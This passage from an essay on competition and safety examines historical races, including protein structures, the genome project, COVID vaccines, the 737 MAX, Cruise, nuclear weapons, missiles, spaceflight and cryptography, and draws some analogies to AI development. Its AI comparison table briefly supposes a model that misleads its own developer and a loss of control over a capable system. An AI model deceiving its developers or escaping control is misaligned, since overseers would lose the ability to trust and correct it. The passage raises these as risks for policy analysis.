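Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure came out. About 8% of ordinary laboratories' structures were in races by this definition. But teams usually can't see their rivals, so they hurry because of the competition they fear. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists could know beforehand, such as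 which organism the protein came from. High-potential proteins (at the 90th percentile) had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for low-potential ones (at the 10th).

Ordinary laboratories finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile. The gap was still about half a standard deviation among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins cannot explain most of the difference.

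Important proteins might be harder to model, so Hill and Stein checked this using structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with mapping a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear coming second. The quality of their work also fell as potential rose, but by only about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition, and consider this a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may have competed a little too.

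Hill and Stein's direct comparison of races with other projects fits less well. Teams in races finished about five months sooner, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein blame the measure, since a team may fear a rival that doesn't exist or not know about one that does. They then used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species, and found that competition did lower quality. That method works only if the structures of human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the fear of being overtaken than about races that were actually close.

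Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those who read that another team was almost certainly doing the same work expected to spend 11 months on it, about a third less than the 17 months expected by those who read that they probably had no rival. The first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks. In a wider survey, 8,237 scientists in several fields mostly gave similar answers. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed that survey, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

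The survey also suggests that scientists overestimate their competition. The structural biologists guessed a 57% chance that another team was doing nearly the same work, even for a project of middling importance. Measured races were far rarer, though that measure doesn't count rivals who gave up early.

Later teams closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality by solving the same proteins again, but the first improvement took three years on average, and the new team usually had to start almost from scratch. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 a structure. The range is wide because they could not always tell whether a team had repeated a structure to improve it.

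In the early days of structural biology, a custom prevented many of these races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams let it finish the work, so announcing progress protected its lead. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce, and biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

These teams cannot see each other's progress, so the study shows little about how a team behaves when it knows it is far ahead. A poor structure also rarely hurts anyone, and another team can replace it.

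### The public genome project and Celera

The Human Genome Project, an international, publicly funded effort, set out in 1990 to read all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years. The public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and concentrated on producing a rough draft first. The two sides finished almost level, announcing their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and publishing them a day apart in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*.

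The public genome project and Celera disclosed very different amounts. The public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to post new stretches of DNA online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera sold access to its database. When it published its draft, it let academic scientists download limited amounts for free, but companies had to sign an agreement. The public project was much more open because of its purpose and its funders, rather than its eight-year head start. It made its rule two years before Celera existed, and it had no investors to repay.

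The public genome project's openness helped its rival, Celera, catch up. Celera's own data covered each letter of the genome about five times on average, and its scientists added public data that covered each letter roughly three more times. The public project could not use Celera's data in return. Leading scientists from the public project later argued that Celera's method would not have worked without this help, but Celera's scientists denied this.

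Both sides in the race to sequence the human genome published before they had finished. The public draft lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes, and had around 150,000 gaps. By 2004, the consortium had reduced the gaps to 341. The haste probably did little harm, because everyone knew the sequence was a draft and later work could fill the gaps without starting again. Hill and Stein likewise argue that rushing wastes much less when the next team can add to the first team's work than when it must repeat it.

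Celera's restrictions seem to have done more lasting damage. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been in the public domain. She found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes, even though the restrictions lasted two years or less and the public project had sequenced all of those genes again by 2003.

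### Vaccines for COVID-19

Moderna and Pfizer (with its German partner BioNTech) both began the main trials of their Covid-19 vaccines on 27 July 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the two vaccines a week apart that December. The race was close, and the winner stood to earn billions of dollars.

On 8 September, the heads of nine companies, including these two and several that were well behind, jointly promised to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and worked. President Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine might arrive before the November election. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. The pledge required little extra of the companies, since the FDA already expected such a trial. But it made it harder for any of them to break the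 pledge if a politician offered early approval, and it protected the public trust they all needed to sell their vaccines.

Companies usually keep a trial's protocol, its detailed plan, confidential while the trial is running. But on 17 September 2020, Moderna published the protocol for its Covid-19 vaccine trial. Pfizer did the same within hours, and AstraZeneca followed two days later. This looks like the unravelling that economists predict, in which one company's disclosure leads others to disclose because silence would suggest they have something to hide.

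A trial protocol sets out in advance what counts as success and when the company may look at the results. Without one, a company could stop the trial when chance happened to favour its vaccine. Pfizer's protocol allowed a first look after only 32 participants had fallen ill, which outside scientists publicly criticised as too few. Pfizer later dropped that look, citing discussions with the FDA, and its first analysis covered 94 cases. In the final analysis, 162 people given a placebo had fallen ill, compared with 8 given the vaccine, so the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 8/162 = 95% of cases.

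Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before publishing any results. Its developers later reported 91.6% efficacy in a trial of about 20,000 people, so the early approval did not lead to a known disaster. But independent scientists noticed inconsistencies in the published figures and could not get the underlying data. The World Health Organization suspended its review in 2021 after inspecting a Russian factory, though dozens of countries still used the vaccine.

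Time pressure also seems to have caused mistakes among companies that had signed the pledge. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people in its trial half a dose instead of a full one. Hill and Stein say the error probably came from haste and could be corrected only by starting again with new volunteers.

Even a careful trial can miss rare dangers. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, the expected number of cases among 15,000 vaccinated trial participants is 0.15, so there will probably be none. Health authorities discovered the rare blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine only in 2021, by tracking millions of recipients. They could do so because doctors reported what happened to their patients, whether or not the company wanted them to.

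### The 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more fuel-efficient engines. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in 2011, Boeing shelved its ideas for a new aircraft and decided to put new engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. The A320neo entered service in January 2016, and Boeing's 737 MAX followed in May 2017.

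The larger engines changed how the 737 handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots and relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. They found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, the airlines and the pilots, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. The pilots' manual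 did not explain the MCAS software. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software went wrong in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. Airlines did not want to pay for their 737 pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required it. Drawing attention to a powerful new system might have led the FAA to require that training. In this case, competition for customers encouraged Boeing to hide a hazard, because disclosure put at risk the savings on training that customers were paying for.

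Airlines employ engineers and test pilots, so they are unusually well-informed buyers. But they did not know how important the system was, so they could not ask for evidence about it, and there was no unravelling.

The FAA was also poorly placed to find the hazard, because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that nearly all manufacturers have this arrangement. When the FAA's technical experts objected, its managers sometimes overruled them at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

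After the first crash, the FAA estimated that unless Boeing changed MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, Good Morning America reported. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The public didn't see the estimate until the committee released it in December 2019.

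Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because Airbus was in the same race and did not produce the same fault. Airbus had an easier task, since the A320 stands higher off the ground and has more room for large engines. Boeing was under greater pressure and had to respond quickly with an older design. Its managers added to the pressure by putting countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind staff of production deadlines, according to WHYY. Boeing's position resembles that of the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which takes risks because it is behind but can still win.

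### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors controlled Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company. By the end of October, Waymo's cars had covered 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Cruise claimed more than 5 million miles of driving.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had reported the crash, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials the next day. What outsiders learned depended on who they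 were:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them at first |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman, and nothing about the dragging |
| State and federal regulators | The full video, or an attempt to play it over a poor internet connection, without mentioning the dragging aloud |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video and, according to Cruise's employees, a full discussion of the dragging |

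The federal road safety regulator received the full video within hours. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only part of the crash, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the department had seen.

Cruise's executives had concentrated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. One senior official wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise told journalists that another driver had caused the crash, which was true and helped the company, but it kept sharing this incomplete account after it knew the rest of what had happened.

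The law firm concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. But it worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024) noted that it also reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise later admitted giving the federal regulator a false report to influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the law firm's conclusion mainly concerned the spoken briefings, while the criminal charge concerned a written report.

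Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, and did not list competition with Waymo among the causes. Cruise was trying to expand at the time, so rivalry may have made bad publicity seem more dangerous, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Waymo, with more driverless experience, had published more. In 2020 it described every collision or contact its cars had been in over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, including collisions that simulations predicted would have happened if a safety driver hadn't intervened. In December 2023 its researchers reported 0.41 crashes with injuries per million driverless miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers. It has since published regular updates with downloadable data. Researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also studied 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than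 among human drivers.

Here the leader was more open than its pursuer, but it also had good results, which a company would be expected to publish. Waymo was much more guarded about how its cars worked. In 2022 it sued to stop California from releasing parts of its permit application, including how it handled emergencies and analysed collisions, arguing that they were trade secrets, and a judge sided with it. Patents and scientific papers suggest that other firms are also open about results and secretive about methods.

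### Who could check, and who could stop them

The size of the lead does not explain the differences between these cases. The vaccine makers were in a close race and so were the aircraft makers, but the vaccine makers published their trial plans while Boeing hid MCAS. Both needed a regulator's approval before they could sell their products. The difference lay partly in who handled the evidence. The FDA receives data on individual patients and reanalyses it, whereas the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's work. Vaccine trials also had independent boards of experts, who could see the results before the company did and recommend stopping the trial.

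Regulators could also sometimes punish concealment quickly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country. In December 2024, General Motors gave up on robotaxis. The $500,000 fine was tiny compared with losing that business. A company that expects to lose its permit for hiding a crash has a good reason to report one, even if the news would help a close rival.

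Liability worked less well as a deterrent. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA, but by then the aircraft had crashed. Fear of being sued cannot explain why American vaccine makers were careful, because federal law protected them from most lawsuits over COVID-19 vaccines. Liability may matter more for companies that face neither a strong regulator nor well-informed buyers.

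Buyers helped safety when they cared about it and could judge it. People would not take a vaccine they distrusted, and doctors and scientists could read the trial protocols on their behalf. Airlines cared about safety, but they also wanted cheap training, and Boeing hid the conflict between the two. Passengers in a driverless car can judge the ride, but they depend on crash reports to judge the risk of a rare crash. American companies have had to file these reports with the federal regulator since 2021.

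AI development shares some of these features but lacks others:

| Feature | Where it mattered | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared measure of quality | Protein structures, whose archive scores every model in the same way | Common for capabilities, rare for safety |
| An approval that depends on evidence | Vaccines and aircraft | American companies can release most models without it |
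| Outsiders who see the raw data | The FDA, and the experts monitoring vaccine trials | Some outside evaluators have access, largely on terms that companies agree to |
| Compulsory reports of accidents | Driverless cars | Some legal duties, with little independent checking of internal incidents |
| A victim or witness outside the company | The Cruise crash | True of the attack on Hugging Face, but not of a model that misleads its own developer |
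| A chance to repair the fault later | Proteins and the genome | True of many faults, but perhaps not of losing control of a very capable system |

Like Boeing, AI companies run most of their own safety tests, and their customers have little reason to ask about dangers to other people. Like Hill and Stein's biologists, AI companies often cannot see how close their rivals are. But unlike Boeing and Pfizer, they can profit from an unreleased product by using it for their own research. Pfizer earned nothing from a vaccine in its laboratory, and Boeing could not use an uncertified 737 MAX to design its next aircraft. Regulators could make both companies wait by controlling sales, but sales controls would put less pressure on an AI company.

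## What do military and state races show?

A government can use a weapon without selling it, much as an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Customers cannot make the government reveal anything, and often no regulator oversees it. Races between states therefore show what happens to secrecy and caution when there is little or no competition for customers.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

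Early in 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split atom released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews.

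Szilard's plan allowed for rivalry between laboratories. Physicists would still send papers to journals, and the date of arrival would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British and American physicists agreed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues refused, partly because they believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep the pact. They also feared losing credit and research funding if others published first. In April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

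The race for scientific credit was close, and it led researchers to disclose their findings, as we would expect from the argument for close races. But the outsiders who acted on those findings were governments preparing for war.

By the spring of 1940, the war had made secrecy easier to accept. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result, but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and gave it up for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit, without government involvement, persuaded American journals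 to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, judges in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German nuclear project, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

The missing papers also made the secret work easier to detect. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he looked through recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one.

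Flerov's letter alone does not explain why Stalin started a weapons programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts in 1941, and that its reports had already made the Kremlin more interested in nuclear science. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after both his scientists and his spies had pressed him to.

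### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

When the US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, it wanted to hide the work from Germany and its allies, the Soviet Union, and most American politicians and voters. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, says the Army succeeded with all of them except the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off its funding, or investigate its leaders after the war. The Army told a few congressional leaders in 1944. Harry Truman received his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Stalin's spies had by then been reporting on the bomb for more than three years. Kokotajlo's essay against secret AI development uses the project as a warning for this reason.

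Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the second copy reassured Soviet scientists that the first was not a trick. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four years after the original was tested. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spying, the Soviet test would probably have happened in 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the stolen material saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, but he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

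American officials thought their nuclear lead was much longer than it was. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

The argument that a large lead encourages secrecy fits the end of the war badly. On 11 August 1945, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the United States published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of how it had built one. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union could easily learn most of the book's contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could discuss. Hiroshima had already shown that the weapon worked, but Soviet engineers learned from the book which problems they had to solve, and spies filled some of the gaps that Smyth had left on purpose.

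### A small group judges a risk to everyone

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen atoms in the air fuse, releasing more heat and eventually burning the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was virtually impossible, because the heat would escape faster than the reaction could replace it.

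Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They also found no danger, but called further work highly desirable because their argument was complicated and rested on limited experiments. The government kept the analysis secret until 1973, so only a small group with security clearances could check a conclusion that mattered to everyone on Earth.

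The group was right about the atmosphere, but weapons scientists working under similar secrecy made a serious mistake a few years later. They assumed that most of the lithium in a new hydrogen bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. When the United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, it released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what they expected, and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Secrecy gave outside physicists no opportunity to find the error, though they might have missed it too.

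Secrecy also put people near the first atomic test at risk. The Army did not warn New Mexicans living nearby before it exploded the bomb in July 1945, and afterwards it said publicly that an ammunition store had blown up.

### Carrying on without a rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that this race was largely an illusion, since Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a project of that size. The Americans therefore had a very large lead but believed it was small or nonexistent.

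By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project because he thought it no longer had a purpose. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. Japan was still fighting, and some hoped the bomb would end the war sooner. The work did not slow down, and the Army tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman's conference with Stalin at Potsdam began.

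Critics of Belfield's argument reply that nobody could have been sure about Germany in 1942, and that a Nazi bomb would have been terrible enough to justify the project. That is a good defence of starting the race, but it does not explain why the project kept its pace in 1945. By then its leaders could have been more cautious without falling behind Germany, but they wanted a weapon to use against Japan and an advantage in dealing with the Soviet Union.

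### How the missile gap grew on paper

The United States later made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example of a leader that thinks it is behind. American intelligence reports, since declassified, show how the mistake developed. The table gives their estimates of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States:

| When analysts made the estimate | Soviet strength they expected |
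|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The true number in 1961 was about four. In a review included in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), intelligence officer Howard Stoertz blamed the error on strict Soviet security and thin evidence. The analysts knew from watching tests that the Soviet missile worked, but they could not see how many the Soviets had built or where they had put them. They decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed some.

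The analysts got better evidence in 1961, including the first positive identification of Soviet launch sites. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Soviet Union had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of its bulky first missiles and wait for a better design. The head of Air Force intelligence still thought it had about 50 launchers, an estimate he based partly on its aggressive foreign policy. Soviet secrecy left room for error, but British analysts had made more accurate estimates in earlier years from much the same raw evidence. American assumptions therefore determined how large the American error was.

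American secrecy also prolonged the fear at home. According to The Space Review, President Eisenhower was privately pleased when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, because the launch made it harder for the Soviet Union to object to satellites flying over its territory. He could not explain this to worried voters without revealing that the United States was planning spy satellites. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy used a leaked Air Force estimate to attack the government over the missile gap. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later said in an interview transcript held by the National Security Archive that he learned the estimate was wrong within about three weeks of taking office.

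### What the mistake cost

The United States kept building after 1961. By 1967 it had 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, as well as its land-based missiles (McNamara, 1967). In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case".

In another part of the interview at the National Security Archive, McNamara said that American planners had not known what the Soviet Union intended, so they had estimated what it could build in seven years and prepared for that. The Soviet Union built less than expected, which left the United States with more weapons than it needed, and this eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up. Satellite photographs could correct the count of existing missiles but could not show what a rival planned to do.

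Fear of a surprise missile attack also led the US Air Force to keep some armed bombers in the air. In January 1961, one broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at a government weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

Revealing the true gap could also be dangerous. In October 1961, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts. The following year, Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could reach American cities. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles and how much to protect Cuba. If the first motive was important, he behaved like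 the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

In this race, the side that was behind had the most to hide. Green and Long's theory explains why states may conceal strong weapons, but Khrushchev was concealing a lack of them. He could boast about Soviet weapons only because nobody could count them.

### Successes in public and failures in private

The space race was closer than either of these contests. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in 1961, and the United States drew ahead in the mid-1960s. Each had reason to fear the other's next flight. Both advertised their achievements because prestige was one of the main prizes.

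The Soviet Union hid most of what lay behind its successes in space. It kept the name of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, secret until he died in 1966. It also denied for two decades that it had tried to land people on the Moon, which led some Americans to believe there had been no race. Competition therefore led the Soviet Union to disclose what its rockets had achieved, but not what the programme was attempting or how often it failed.

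The worst failure came from the closely related missile programme. In October 1960, a fuelled R-16, a new long-range missile, caught fire and exploded with people working around it at the site from which the Soviet Union also launched its spacecraft. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had hurried the work. Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) calls it a rush job, intended to answer the American Atlas missile. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, he and the designer hoped to please Khrushchev by launching before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, although the control system still had faults.

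Estimates of the death toll range from 60 to 150, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*. The government announced that Nedelin, who was among the dead, had died in an air crash. An Italian news agency reported the explosion that December, and the CIA collected similar accounts from informants. But Soviet readers had to wait until 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* published the story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

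A few weeks after the Soviet R-16 missile exploded, an American Titan missile exploded in California. Nobody was hurt, because the Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket. Both countries were in the same race, so race pressure alone cannot explain why the R-16 explosion killed so many people.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the pressure.

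The space agency NASA ran the investigation itself and published its findings within about ten weeks. Congressional committees questioned its managers in public. But NASA was not completely open. Its administrator, James Webb, resisted giving Congress an earlier internal review that had criticised the company building the spacecraft. A senator had found out about the review and asked for it.

NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin air used at launch. It flew no astronauts for the next 20 months, even though it had promised to reach the Moon before 1970. This is the clearest example here of a front-runner slowing down for safety, but both sides paused after visible deaths, whatever their position in the race. The Soviet Union stopped its crewed flights for 18 months over nearly the same period, after cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft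 crashed in April 1967. NASA also had little choice, because it could not put another crew into a spacecraft it knew was a fire trap.

Hiding a failure can keep a rival from learning of a danger. In March 1961, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union did not admit it until 1986. An earlier announcement might have made NASA more careful. But American laboratories had already had similar fires, and NASA had not drawn the right lesson from them.

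### A discovery that nobody else knew about

A government agency gained a lead of several years in cryptography, the study of secret codes, without anyone outside knowing there was a race. In 1970, as far as the public knew, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that year that this might be unnecessary, because the receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973.

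A small example shows how such a system works. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the secret exponent. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method on ordinary computers can recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

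GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but kept the discovery from everyone else. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman reached the idea independently and published it in 1976. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

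The case supports the claim that a developer far ahead can keep its work secret. It also shows that a hidden lead may be worth little, because GCHQ made little use of the invention, which ran slowly on the computers of the time. After publication, outside researchers tested and improved the method, and companies used it to protect payments and messages on the internet.

The NSA did use another hidden lead partly for safety. In the 1970s, it advised IBM on a cipher that became an American standard. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful attack and built the cipher to resist it. At the NSA's request, they kept the attack secret until outsiders rediscovered it around 1990. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to use a shorter key, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that broke the cipher in less than three days by trying one key after another. For years, outsiders suspected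 that the agency had planted a weakness, and they couldn't tell whether any given secret design choice protected them or exposed them.

### What explains the secrecy?

| Programme | Position in its race | Purpose | Political system | What it kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Far ahead, but long feared it was behind | Military | Democracy | Its existence, from nearly everyone |
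| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | Behind | Military | One-party state | How few there were |
| Soviet space programme | Ahead, then behind | Prestige and military | One-party state | Most failures, and its Moon plans |
| NASA | Behind, then ahead | Mostly civilian | Democracy | Comparatively little |
| American spy satellites | Ahead | Military | Democracy | Their existence |
| GCHQ's cryptography | Far ahead without knowing it | Intelligence | Democracy | The invention |

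Military or intelligence purposes explain the secrecy better than the size of the lead does. Programmes that were ahead, behind and nearly level all hid important facts. A democracy can also be both open and secretive in the same field. The United States launched astronauts in front of television cameras while disguising its first spy satellites as scientific missions. A 1958 law required NASA to share its results as widely as practicable, but no such law applied to the spy satellites.

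The political system had more effect on what happened after a failure. NASA depended on Congress for money, and reporters knew within hours that three astronauts had died. The Soviet government could falsely tell its citizens that a marshal had died in an air crash. But Soviet spacecraft used rockets adapted from missiles, and the same organisations built both, so it is hard to separate the effects of one-party rule from those of military purpose. Six well-known programmes, most of them from one long rivalry, are too few to settle the question.

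Like NASA, AI companies want the world to admire their results, but like GCHQ, they can use a discovery without revealing it. These cases suggest that if governments come to treat AI mainly as a weapon, secrecy will grow whether or not the race is close.

Countries that led these races rarely used their advantage to act more cautiously. The most ambitious attempt came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. It offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused. The United States kept building and testing bombs while it sought an agreement.

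### Do spies make a race more dangerous?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that espionage usually makes a race more dangerous. Spies help the laggard catch up, make the rivals more hostile, and tell each side how far the other has got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all three effects can make a disaster more likely. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If espionage halves the lead and raises enmity to 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

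There is some historical evidence that spying can make an arms race more dangerous. The discovery in 1946 that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had spied for the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. In 1948, Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of South Korea because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the new Soviet atomic bomb would deter the Americans. If spying gave the Soviet Union the bomb two or three years sooner, it may have helped cause the Korean War.

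In Stafford and colleagues' model, a smaller gap is sometimes safer because the laggard becomes less desperate. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* acknowledges this but expects the added hostility to matter more. That is a judgement, since the models do not show which effect is larger.

Spying can also calm a race. In a historical essay, the CIA (1975) credits agents, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the "information gap" about Soviet missiles in late 1961. A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that a leader needs some information of this kind before it can use its lead for safety.

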